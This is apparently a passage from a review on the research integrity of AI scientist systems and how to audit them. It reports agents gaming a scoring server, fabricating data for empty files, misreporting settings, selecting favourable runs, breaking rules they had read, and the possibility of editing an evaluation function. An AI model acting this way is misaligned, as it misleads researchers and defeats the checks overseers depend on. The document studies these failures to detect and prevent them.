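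These announcements did not affect the benchmark's results, because the game computed the score. A system that grades itself could have reported the same statements as findings in a paper.

### Automated alignment researchers

An independent score doesn't solve the problem if agents can submit to it as often as they like. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker and less accurate model. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

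PGR = (score of the method − score of the weak model) / (score with correct labels − score of the weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, and a new method gets it to 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They did not have the correct labels, but they could submit unlimited predictions to a server for scoring. Wen and colleagues point out that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set.

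The agents exploited this in several ways. Some trained the same method with many random seeds, picked the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also used the scores to work out some of the hidden labels. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model altogether. That produced a high PGR without any progress on the problem of learning from a weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

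Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The 0.97 still comes from data on which the agents received feedback throughout, so it is probably somewhat too high, but lucky seeds can hardly explain a rise from 0.23. The comparison with people also favours the agents, which put in 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112.

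Results on other data are better evidence. The researchers took the agents' two best methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it brought no significant improvement. They tested only one method there and scored it in a simple way, so this is weak evidence that the methods fail on large models. But the methods worked best on the data where the agents had developed them.

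In a follow-up, Anthropic had agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. A monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of their work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

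## What do the code and run history show that the methods section leaves out?

A paper's methods section is a short account written after the experiments. If a human researcher misremembers how she picked her test data, there may be nothing to check her account against. By contrast, an AI scientist system works almost entirely through files, so most of its choices leave a record that anyone with the files can compare with the paper.

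### A constructed example

The following paper and records are invented. Suppose an AI scientist system has developed a spam filter, and its paper contains this paragraph:

> We evaluate our filter on the benchmark's test set and compare it with the published baseline by F1 score. We chose all settings on the validation set. Our filter reaches an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the baseline.

The system's files contain six records of the same experiment:

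| Record | Contents | What a reader of the paragraph doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Test the filter on the standard benchmark and on evasive spam. Report F1 for spam." | The user asked for a second dataset |
| Plan | Both datasets, with all 1,000 test messages of the benchmark | The system intended to use both |
| Data-loading code | `load_dataset("mail", split="test[:500]")` | The test used only the first 500 messages |
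| Evaluation function | `f1_score(y, pred, average="weighted")` | The two F1 scores come from different formulas |
| Run history | Twelve versions; best F1 on evasive spam 0.31; dataset then dropped | The filter failed on the harder data |
| Selection record | "Version 7: highest test score" | The system used the test set to choose the version |

The whole improvement comes from the evaluation function. Of the 500 messages, 25 are spam. Version 7 catches 20 of them and wrongly flags 10 ordinary messages, so its F1 for spam is 2 × 20 / (2 × 20 + 10 + 5) = 0.73, the same as the baseline's. The "weighted" option averages the F1 scores for spam and ordinary messages, weighted by the number of messages in each group, which gives 0.05 × 0.73 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.97. A filter that lets everything through would score 0.93 by this formula.

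Finding all the problems takes more than one record. The code shows that the test used 500 messages, but only the prompt shows that the user also wanted a test on evasive spam. The run history shows why the evasive spam test is missing.

### The prompt and the plan

The prompt shows whether the researchers or the system made a choice. In the papers that Beel and colleagues examined, for example, the researchers chose the single small dataset. But the user's text is only part of the prompt. The AI Scientist v2 adds built-in instructions, one of which rules out ideas that need "resources beyond what an academic lab could afford". An auditor who saw only the user's text would miss this possible reason for a small test.

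The plan shows what the system intended to do before it had results. Yamada and colleagues published the idea file for their accepted workshop paper along with an annotated copy of the paper, so outsiders can compare the two. The idea file listed four established datasets and a comparison with other approaches to compositional generalization. Arithmetic problems replaced the datasets, and the paper introduces them as "a simple yet illustrative task". That wording makes the arithmetic sound like a deliberate focus, and the paper doesn't mention that the datasets or the comparison had been planned.

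The measure of success also changed. The system's method was to add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction error + *λ* × penalty.

According to the paper, the penalty is the average squared change in the network's hidden state from one input step to the next, weighted by *λ*. Smaller changes were expected to make the network build its answers from reusable parts. The plan called for testing this with "compositionality metrics", separate measures of how the network represents its input, but the paper uses the penalty itself. It reports that the penalty fell as *λ* rose, and treats this as evidence that the method "effectively enforces compositionality". Yamada and colleagues call this inference "a stretch" in their annotations. Raising *λ* makes training put more weight on reducing the penalty, which will almost always lower it, so this check could hardly have failed.

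Luo and colleagues observed that when an idea file did not specify benchmarks, The AI Scientist v2 occasionally made up new datasets, even though the researchers had supplied suitable ones. When a plan names no dataset, the data-loading code is therefore worth reading closely.

### The code that loads the data

Data-loading code shows which data the system used and how much of it. Luo and colleagues found in the code that seven of their noisy-label runs used subsets or synthetic datasets.

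The workshop paper's methods section describes a training set of 1,000 randomly generated expressions, such as "3+4", and a test set of 200 "expressions not seen during training". The test expressions need to be new because the paper is about how networks handle new combinations, but Yamada and colleagues found an overlap of about 57% between the two sets in the code. If that is the share of test expressions that also occur in the training set, about 114 of the 200 were not new.

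The overlap doesn't require any intent to cheat. If a program draws 1,000 training expressions at random from *N* equally likely ones, a test expression drawn the same way has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)¹⁰⁰⁰

of being in the training set. This comes to 57% when *N* is about 1,200. Short expressions made of digits and a few operators could easily produce such a small pool. A line of code that removed duplicates would have prevented the problem.

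The overlap can inflate the accuracy, which the paper reports as about 84% for the basic network. If the network got all the repeated expressions right (57% of the total), its accuracy on the new ones was only (84 − 57) / 43, or about 63%.

Second, it makes a useful method harder to recognise. Suppose the penalty improved accuracy on new expressions by 10 points and made no difference to repeated ones. Accuracy on the whole test set would rise by only 4.3 points. With 200 test expressions, the standard error of each score is about 2.6 points, so the experiment could easily miss the improvement. The paper's main finding is that the penalty did not help, so the faulty data made a negative result less reliable rather than making the method look good.

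The workshop reviewers scored the paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Their criticisms, as Yamada and colleagues summarise them, do not include the overlap. The reviewers asked for a better explanation of why penalising changes in the hidden state should help, but the code applies the penalty to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol before the network combines them. The reviewers had no reason to doubt the paper's description, so they asked about a method that the system had not tested.

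### The code that computes the score

The name of a metric can often refer to several formulas. The workshop paper reports 84% "accuracy", but its network outputs a number, and the code counts that number as correct if it is close enough to the right answer. The paper mentions a tolerance without giving its size. If the right answer is 12, an output of 12.4 is correct with a tolerance of 0.5 and wrong with a tolerance of 0.1. Without the code, a reader can't tell how strict the test was or compare the score with another network's.

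Human researchers' published code often differs from their papers, too. For *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and code from problems users reported on GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce earlier work. They left out ordinary bugs, trivial details and settings that a user can easily change, so that each mismatch affects the science.

One of these mismatches concerns a score for how confident a language model should be in its answer to a question. According to the paper, the score is the share of correct answers among several attempts. The code takes the maximum instead, which is 1 if any attempt is correct and 0 otherwise. If a model makes ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of being right, its average score would be 0.2 by the paper's formula and 0.89 by the code's. The code also computes the share of correct answers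 but never uses it for the confidence score.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych stress that mismatches between a paper and its code often have innocent causes. One person may write the paper and another the code, or someone may update the code and forget the text. Mismatches are also common. The researchers confirmed 129 in 20 papers on language and image processing, more than six per paper, though the sample was not random because each paper was already known to contain at least one. Still, a mismatch in an AI-written paper does not by itself indicate a fault peculiar to AI.

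### The run history and the selection record

For every version of an experiment, The AI Scientist v2 stores the plan, code, error messages, running time, scores, plots and feedback. Its default limits allow 21 versions in the first stage and 12 in each of the other three, or 57 in total. A four-page workshop paper can't describe them all and isn't expected to list every crashed program, but the omissions matter if a version the system dropped tested the same claim and produced a different result.

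An auditor also has to know what the labels in the history mean. The AI Scientist v2 marks a version as "buggy" if its program crashes or if a model that inspects the plots finds them unclear or misleading. Some "buggy" versions may therefore contain valid results. An auditor would overestimate the failures by counting them all as failed experiments, and might miss an unwelcome result by ignoring them all.

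The annotations to the workshop paper show how a write-up can drift from the runs behind it:

| Setting | According to the paper | According to the team's check |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the penalty (*λ*) | Tested 0.3 and 0.7, among others | Tested 0.01 instead of these two |
| Dropout rate, a safeguard against memorisation | Tested 0.2, among others | Tested 0.3 instead |
| Passes through the training data | Always 30 | Tested 10, 30 and 50 |

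These errors probably don't change the paper's conclusion, but the paper lists settings the system never tried. Another error does affect a conclusion, and a careful reader could find it without the code. The text reports that adding an attention mechanism, which lets the network focus on relevant parts of the input, left accuracy about the same, but the paper's figure shows that the network with attention reached 100%, far above the basic network.

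The selection record should explain why one run became the paper, including whether test scores influenced the choice. People helped select the workshop papers. Lu and colleagues list three criteria: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. The selection process did not screen out the overlap between training and test data, even though correct code was one of the criteria.

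Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which student's work is ready for submission. They wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it does. Selection is legitimate for that purpose, and they disclosed it in their report. But nothing in the manuscript shows that it was the best of several, so anyone who read only the manuscript would overestimate the quality of the system's usual output.

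### Can a language model find the mismatches?

Reading all these files takes much longer than reading a paper, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it instead. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models a paper and its code and asked them to list mismatches between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the 92 real mismatches.

The mismatches that the models reported were usually real. On the 20 papers, GPT-5 reported 70 mismatches that were not already known, and the researchers confirmed 60 of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they confirmed 48 of 51. A mismatch reported by such a model is therefore worth following up, but finding none is weak evidence that the paper matches its code.

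Details that are in the code but missing from the paper were the hardest to find. On the full dataset, which also includes 543 mismatches that GPT-5 had inserted into real code, GPT-5 found 52% of these omissions, compared with 70% of the cases where the paper described a step that the code lacked. The model can check for a missing step by looking in the code for each step the paper describes, but to find an omission it has to decide which of thousands of lines of code the paper should have mentioned. The use of an undisclosed subset of the test data is often an omission of this kind, such as the short `[:500]` in the constructed example.

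Long inputs make mismatches harder to detect. GPT-5 found 78% of them when the relevant code came early in the input and 51% when it came very late. A complete run history with dozens of versions would be longer than most of the inputs in this test, so adding records can also make the important one harder to find.

Newer models do better. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Dude* that GPT-5.4 found 58.7% of the real mismatches in the same dataset, although they used a different model to judge the answers. Having separate agents search from paper to code and from code to paper raised the share found to 75.0%, but precision, the share of reports that were correct, fell from 91.5% to 74.2%. Many of the new false alarms concerned code that no paper needs to describe, and the finished system adds steps to filter these out.

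### Detecting poor benchmarks and metrics

Luo and colleagues tested a broader kind of audit, in which a model had to judge whether a project contained a particular failure. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects by the two AI scientist systems, half flawed and half clean. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. In one condition, it received the task description, the finished paper and a list of rules for detecting the failure. In the other, it also received the logs and code.

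| Failure | Records | Accuracy | Flawed projects flagged | Clean projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Paper | 57.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Paper, logs and code | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Metric misuse | Paper | 49.0% | 42% | 44% |
| Metric misuse | Paper, logs and code | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone was of little use. The logs and code helped with both failures, but the auditor still raised many false alarms. These would be a bigger problem in practice, where fewer than half of all projects may be flawed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have inappropriate benchmarks. With full records, the auditor would flag 87 of these and 378 of the 900 clean ones, so only 19% of its warnings would be correct.

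The preprint overstates the statistical evidence for benchmark selection. It reports a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for every failure, but the accuracies in the table correspond to 115 and 145 correct answers out of 200, and the same test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.002. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for metric misuse have another weakness. The researchers had found no natural cases of deliberate misuse, so they created the flawed cases by editing ordinary projects by hand. The test therefore measures how well the auditor finds planted faults. Real faults might be subtler or leave no trace in the logs.

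Given only the paper and the task description, the auditor did no better than guessing. This is also surprising, because it should have flagged any paper that left out a metric the user had asked for. Either most of the planted faults were of another kind, or the auditor failed to make a simple comparison.

Luo and colleagues report in the journal version that logs and code raised overall accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5%. This version uses a revised test set and adds undisclosed data substitution as a fifth category. They describe their auditor as a set of hand-written rules for known faults, not a general-purpose checker of scientific work.

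### Why benchmark choice stays hard to judge

Even with full records, the auditor wrongly flagged 42% of the projects with acceptable benchmarks. A stronger model would probably do better, but the task itself is also difficult because a poor benchmark may appear in the prompt, plan, code and paper without any contradiction. An auditor checking for a replaced dataset or a switched metric can look for two records that disagree.

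The auditor has to compare the chosen datasets with others the system could have used, which the files may not mention. Luo and colleagues solved this by giving the auditor the full list of available benchmarks. In ordinary use no such list exists, so the auditor would need to know the field well enough to write one.

The rules also leave a lot to judgement. One covers benchmarks that give "suspiciously high performance", but a good method can score high on a fair test. Another covers systems that ignore harder benchmarks "without justification", but a language model can write a justification for almost any choice. People labelled the projects by hand to provide the test's correct answers, so some of the auditor's errors may be cases on which experts would disagree.

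The answer also depends on the claim, so a system could make the same experiment acceptable by rewriting one sentence of the abstract.

Some habits don't show up in the records of a single project. Agent Laboratory, for example, tended to take the first four datasets on a list, which became visible only over many runs.

The run history is most useful when the system tried a harder dataset and then dropped it. In the constructed example, the user asked for a test on evasive spam, the filter scored 0.31, and the paper doesn't mention the test. An auditor can see this omission without judging how difficult evasive spam is.

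## Why do the systems make these choices, and do newer models still make them?

A run history can show that a system dropped a hard dataset, but it often doesn't show why, and how to prevent it depends on the reason. A better prompt may be enough if the system dropped the dataset because its prompt forbade it to stop, but probably not if the system picks whatever makes its results look good.

### Six explanations and what they predict

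| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Deliberate flattery | The system chooses what makes its results look best, and changes its choice when something else would look better |
| Pressure to finish | Failures cluster where honest work would have to stop, and become rarer when the prompt allows stopping |
| Convenience | The system shrinks its tests when time or computing power is short, but not otherwise |
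| Wording and order | Choices change with details of the prompt that have no scientific relevance |
| Selection by test score | Most runs may be sound, but the ones that become papers are too flattering |
| Habits from the literature | The system prefers familiar data and positive results without any instruction to do so |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same system. Luo and colleagues suggest that "optimization pressure" led the systems to put convenience or apparent gains ahead of the protocol, but they did not vary the pressure, so their experiments can't test that explanation.

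### SciIntegrity-Bench

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 33 research tasks. There were three tasks for each of eleven kinds of misconduct, and every task contained a trap. Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 231 runs. The models worked as simple agents that could run code and write files, without the planning stages and judges of a full AI scientist system.

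One task supplied a file that was supposed to hold sensor readings from industrial machines but contained only nine column headings. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave figures for vibration and temperature, named four machines that appeared nowhere in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule.

The researchers graded the runs by hand, using checklists they had written in advance. A run failed if it involved misconduct, and was flawed if the work was unsound but not dishonest. The counts below follow from the paper's tables and percentages:

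| Kind of misconduct | Failed | Failed or flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 7 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Inventing missing data | 7 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Inventing steps of a procedure | 5 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Treating correlation as causation | 4 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Ignoring anomalies, overconfidence, untraceable totals (three categories) | 11 of 63 | 16 of 63 |
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 1 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
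| Silently simplifying the task | 1 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Tuning on test data | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Cherry-picking metrics | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| **All** | **36 of 231 (15.6%)** | **79 of 231 (34.2%)** |

The paper's introduction mentions failure rates above 80% in some categories, but the rates are that high only if flawed runs count as failures. Failures also varied a lot by model, with Claude failing one of its 33 tasks, GPT two and Kimi 2.5 Pro twelve.

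This pattern is consistent with agents acting dishonestly because they are under pressure to finish. An agent without data, or without access to the program it was told to use, can't finish the task honestly, but an agent that has to pick four benchmarks can, because a varied selection takes little more work than an easy one. The benchmark and metric tasks both have good honest answers, although Yang and colleagues describe every task as a dilemma in which admitting failure is the only correct response. The benchmark tasks also gave the agents an easy opportunity to make themselves look good, and they took it in only one run, which suggests that this wasn't their main aim.

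The low failure rates are only weak evidence that newer models choose well. One failure in 21 is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%, and no failures in 21 with a true rate of up to 16%. The checklist for benchmarks is also lenient. One of the tasks closely copies Luo and colleagues' experiment, but a run fails only if it picks all its datasets from the easiest or largest and says nothing about how representative they are. A selection of three easy datasets and one hard one would pass, even though it would add to the bias that Luo and colleagues measured.

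The metric tasks had little to do with an agent's own results. In one, the agent received a finished table comparing two versions of a recommender system and had to advise whether to launch the new one. The table showed the unfavourable figures, such as user complaints, alongside the favourable ones, and the agent had no method of its own to promote.

### Removing the pressure to finish

The prompt put the agents under heavy pressure not to quit. Its "Strictly Forbidden" list included giving up because of missing data. It also offered a command for leaving an unsolvable task, but called this "project failure". Yang and colleagues counted an honest exit as the right response, so their main results describe agents whose instructions discouraged it.

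To measure the effect, the researchers ran the three missing-data tasks again, three times per model, with and without these instructions:

| | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent generated synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Agent generated it and did not disclose it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Pressure therefore seems to explain why agents hide invented data, but not why they invent it. The fall in undisclosed use is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), although this calculation treats repeated runs of the same model on the same task as independent.

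The run-by-run results in the appendix are less uniform than the percentages suggest. Under pressure, six of the models generated data in every run on two of the tasks, the empty sensor file and a set of ocean measurements with large gaps. No model did so on the third task, which contained a week of real electricity data. GPT 5.2 generated none in any of its 18 runs, so the abstract's statement that all seven models did so doesn't fit the appendix. (GPT 5.2 did fail one missing-data task in the main experiment.)

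Ten of the 13 undisclosed cases come from the sensor file, and the other three are Kimi's runs on the ocean data, so most of the evidence for the prompt's effect comes from one task. The appendix marks three runs without pressure, all by GLM 5 Pro, as only partly disclosed. If these count as undisclosed, the rate without pressure rises to 7.9%, and the difference is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). The main experiment had a higher failure rate on missing data (7 of 21, or 33%) than the repeated runs, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

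Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining synthetic data to an "intrinsic completion bias", which they trace to training that rewards finished answers over refusals. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with different training. Some pressure also remained under the milder prompt, because the task still asked for a report.

In another setting, removing the pressure did stop the misconduct. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that gradually came to treat a firm rule as negotiable as they met repeated obstacles. Without cues of urgency, agents at the same dead end refused and explained why. Refusing may be easier when a rule blocks every option than when an agent can always generate plausible numbers.

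### Convenience

In Agent Laboratory's logs, the stated reason for using other data was faster training or prototyping, and The AI Scientist v2 limits each run to an hour. Convenience is therefore a good explanation for some of the smaller test sets, but agents cut down their experiments even when they have plenty of time.

Agents had no time limit in *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of follow-up papers, and for six of the fifteen projects they had a machine with eight high-end graphics chips. They still reduced the required work without permission in about a third of the run histories that the researchers read. This may be partly because agents misjudge how much work their resources allow. Kirgis and colleagues list poor awareness of resources among the recurring failures of their agents.

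*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange medical care for patients, found that runs with rule violations tended to be longer, which suggests that the agents weren't breaking rules to save effort. Among runs that achieved every required outcome, those that broke a rule took 80 steps and those that didn't took 56. When the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same case, the one with the violation was shorter in only 33% of 75 pairs. This is only weak evidence about research agents, because a step in that benchmark takes little time, whereas evaluating a model on a full dataset can take hours.

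### Wording, selection and the literature

One of the best-supported findings in Luo and colleagues' study is that both systems are sensitive to the order and framing of their prompts. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a newer study, shows that wording can also change the success criterion. Two coding agents each analysed a social science question 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt that also stated a belief about the answer. For one agent, the share of estimates that significantly supported the belief rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error. But its final verdict supported the belief in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under the neutral prompt. The agent also applied strict rules for reaching a verdict less often. Under the neutral prompt, 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule fixed in advance, compared with 2 of 20 when the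 prompt stated the belief.

That agent was agreeing with the user rather than promoting its own work. Models seem to resist such influence better when the request is blunt. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an earlier test in which two coding agents kept their estimates stable when the user explicitly asked for a significant result, but changed them when the user framed the same request as bounding uncertainty. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports that users sometimes succeeded by asking the agent for "valid reasons" to remove the one date that kept a result from being significant.

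Choosing runs by test score can favor flawed ones even when no run involves bad intent. In both AI scientist systems, the developers give the judges the test scores, and a better model would not change that. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the highest-scoring runs were disproportionately ones that had broken the rules. Suppose one run in ten uses easier data without reporting it and therefore scores higher than any honest run. A system that makes ten runs and publishes the best would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of publishing a flawed one. SciIntegrity-Bench could not detect this problem because each agent produced only one report.

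The influence of the literature is the least tested of the six explanations. Chauhan argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI scientist systems learn from and cite a literature with too many positive results and too few null ones. Chauhan estimates that a pipeline of retrieval, generation and automated review could make this distortion about 2.2 times as large, but bases the figure on rough calculations about drug discovery, psychology and cancer biology, not on an experiment with agents. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied reported negative results in both papers, which would be unexpected if they had a strong habit of positive reporting. The literature's influence may still explain a preference for famous datasets, but Luo and colleagues deliberately excluded fame from their experiment, so it does not test this.

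### Do the systems intend to mislead?

Intent can't be observed directly, but if a system were trying to flatter its results, its choices would depend on which option gave better-looking results, and its records might show that it was doing this deliberately. Luo and colleagues found no such dependence in their metric experiment.

The failures in *Into the Unknown* mostly look like carelessness too. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' breakdown of the automated judge's verdicts, the papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced to a source. They failed only 8% of the checks on honest baselines, 5% of those on selective reporting and 1% of those on hard-coded results.

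In two typical mismatches, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds where the agent had run nine. Both errors make the work look more thorough than it was, but an agent that wrote its paper from its plan instead of its logs would make the same errors without any intent to mislead.

Some agents also reported results that weakened their own claims. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost when fitted to the full dataset. The method also did worse on all three materials the researchers wanted it to transfer to. The researchers thought the agent stopped improving the method too early, but it reported these shortcomings in the paper.

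InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, provides the clearest evidence that agents knowingly select favorable results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of the full report, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their transcripts show that they were aware of this, but they disclosed it only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the effect of the selection.

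An agent that knowingly selects its best results may not intend to deceive. Reporting the best of several runs is common in machine learning, and the agent may have learned it as normal practice. It still misleads the reader if it leaves the selection out of its report.

The agents in InnovationEval and in Wen and colleagues' study had a score to raise, and Wen's agents exploited a scoring server. Agents with an open question and no target, like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study, mostly designed weak tests and reported the disappointing results. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that whether agents flatter their results depends more on having a number to maximise than on a general tendency to make their work look good.

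### Newer models on long projects

If newer models were simply better researchers, they should also do well in complete projects. *Into the Unknown* gives a mixed answer. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers met every condition of the integrity check, and how many met at least 90% of them:

| Agent | Met every condition | Met at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
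| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Six others, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The six lowest-scoring agents therefore failed because of more than one slip per paper. But one company's models improved quickly. Claude Opus 5 met 60% of the integrity conditions on average, while Opus 5.5 met 90%.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the model that came first, so its judgments may have been biased towards its own work. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues also used a second, more lenient judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and it too found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then those based on open-weight models. Bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's lead.

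Some failures that were rare in SciIntegrity-Bench were common in *Into the Unknown*. No run in SciIntegrity-Bench tuned a method on test data, but 23 of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* used held-out data during development. One run in 21 silently simplified its task in SciIntegrity-Bench, while agents reduced the required work in a third of the run histories in *Into the Unknown*. The standards are not identical, and agents may have disclosed some of those reductions in their papers. But most of the agents in *Into the Unknown* were newer than the models in SciIntegrity-Bench, so the age of the models can't explain why the short tasks in SciIntegrity-Bench went better.

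Run length itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Longer runs had lower integrity scores, but the link disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the task. The number of choices and how they arise may matter more. A short task gives the agent one choice, while a complete project contains hundreds, most of which arise as details of some other job, such as getting a program to run.

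### Knowing a rule and breaking it

The task instructions in *Into the Unknown* listed the conduct that the judge would check, so ignorance of the rules can hardly explain the agents' choices. Studies of other kinds of work have measured how often agents break rules they have read.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined 1,016 violations of rules in the agents' working documents. In 99.1% of them, the agent had opened the text that contained the rule. In a smaller sample of 98 cases, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting in 87. One agent noted that a payment procedure was only for resending payments that the bank had returned, and then used it for something else. Agents most often cited the user's goal to justify breaking a rule. *BABA-Bench* found the same pattern with consent. Agents read the guidance on when to get consent in 76% of runs, but often went ahead without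 it.

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, for example to make bookings. Researchers showed each model the pages it had seen during its task and asked about them directly. The models identified most of the harms they had gone on to cause. Without step-by-step reasoning during the task, they read the relevant facts but did not connect them, and with it they connected the facts but still confirmed the harmful action.

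This can also happen within a short research task. One task in SciIntegrity-Bench concerned a chain of shops that set each month's advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales. High sales therefore led to more advertising, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of advertising. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted a possible correction in a code comment, did not use it, and reported a return of about 1,099%.

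These findings make it likely that the newer models in SciIntegrity-Bench did well on the benchmark and metric tasks partly because the tasks made the choice obvious, but they don't prove it, since none of them concerns the choice of benchmarks. Luo and colleagues also asked openly for four datasets in their prompt, so the bias of The AI Scientist v2 can't be due only to the choice being hidden. It may have more to do with the older models, or with the instruction to pick benchmarks that suited the algorithm's strengths.

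An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving an old and a new model the same SPR tasks, once as a direct question and once as part of a complete project, and grading all the runs the same way. If newer models are simply better, the new model should choose well in both settings. If visibility matters, both models should do worse in the project than on the question. Reliably distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 25% one would take about 50 runs of each kind, more than twice as many as SciIntegrity-Bench had per category.

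*SEAM* copied runs just before the agent confirmed an action, let one copy continue, and asked the other whether the action should go ahead. Researchers could do the same just before a system finalises its choice of datasets. If the questioned copy objects to an easy selection while the other copy uses it, the model knew the selection was poor and didn't apply that knowledge. The researchers would also have to ask about good selections, because a model that objects to every selection when questioned has not recognised which ones are poor.

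## Which designs stop a system from choosing its own easy test?

If a model can recognise a poor test and still use it, repeating the rules in the prompt may not be enough. Developers can instead take some choices away from the system, or make it commit to them early and keep a record. Five designs do this, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

| Design | Failures it targets | Evidence so far |
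|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and data that the system can't edit | Replaced data, metric switching | A small direct test, which exposed a new problem |
| Test scores hidden from the component that selects runs | Post-hoc selection | A test of a related design on eight datasets |
| Datasets and metrics registered before any run | Metric switching, moved criteria, dropped datasets | In use among researchers, but untested in AI scientist systems |
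| Benchmarks inherited from a published paper | Easy benchmarks, weak baselines | One system, with no comparison group |
| Every claim linked to a run | Claims that no experiment supports | An audit by the developers on three tasks |

### An evaluator the system can't edit

The simplest design is to have a person write the test. Autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, has three main files: one with the data preparation and scoring code, one with the code that trains a small language model, and one with a person's instructions. The agent may edit only the training code. It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improves. In a run described in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments.

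The choice of metric also closes a loophole. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and the usual error measure is an average per token. Suppose two models each have a total error of 700 on the same 1,000 bytes of text, but one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 500. Their errors per token are 2.8 and 1.4, so the second looks twice as good. Autoresearch uses bits per byte instead:

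bits per byte = total error / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Both models score 1.01, so an agent would gain nothing by splitting the text differently.

When every experiment uses the same data and scoring formula, an agent that follows its instructions can't switch to easier ones. But *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the autoresearch code, points out that nothing technical stops that system's agent from changing the evaluation function. It is safer to compute the score outside the code that agents can edit and to check their edits for tampering, as in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026). Even an external evaluator can give an invalid answer a good score if it checks only the format, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026).

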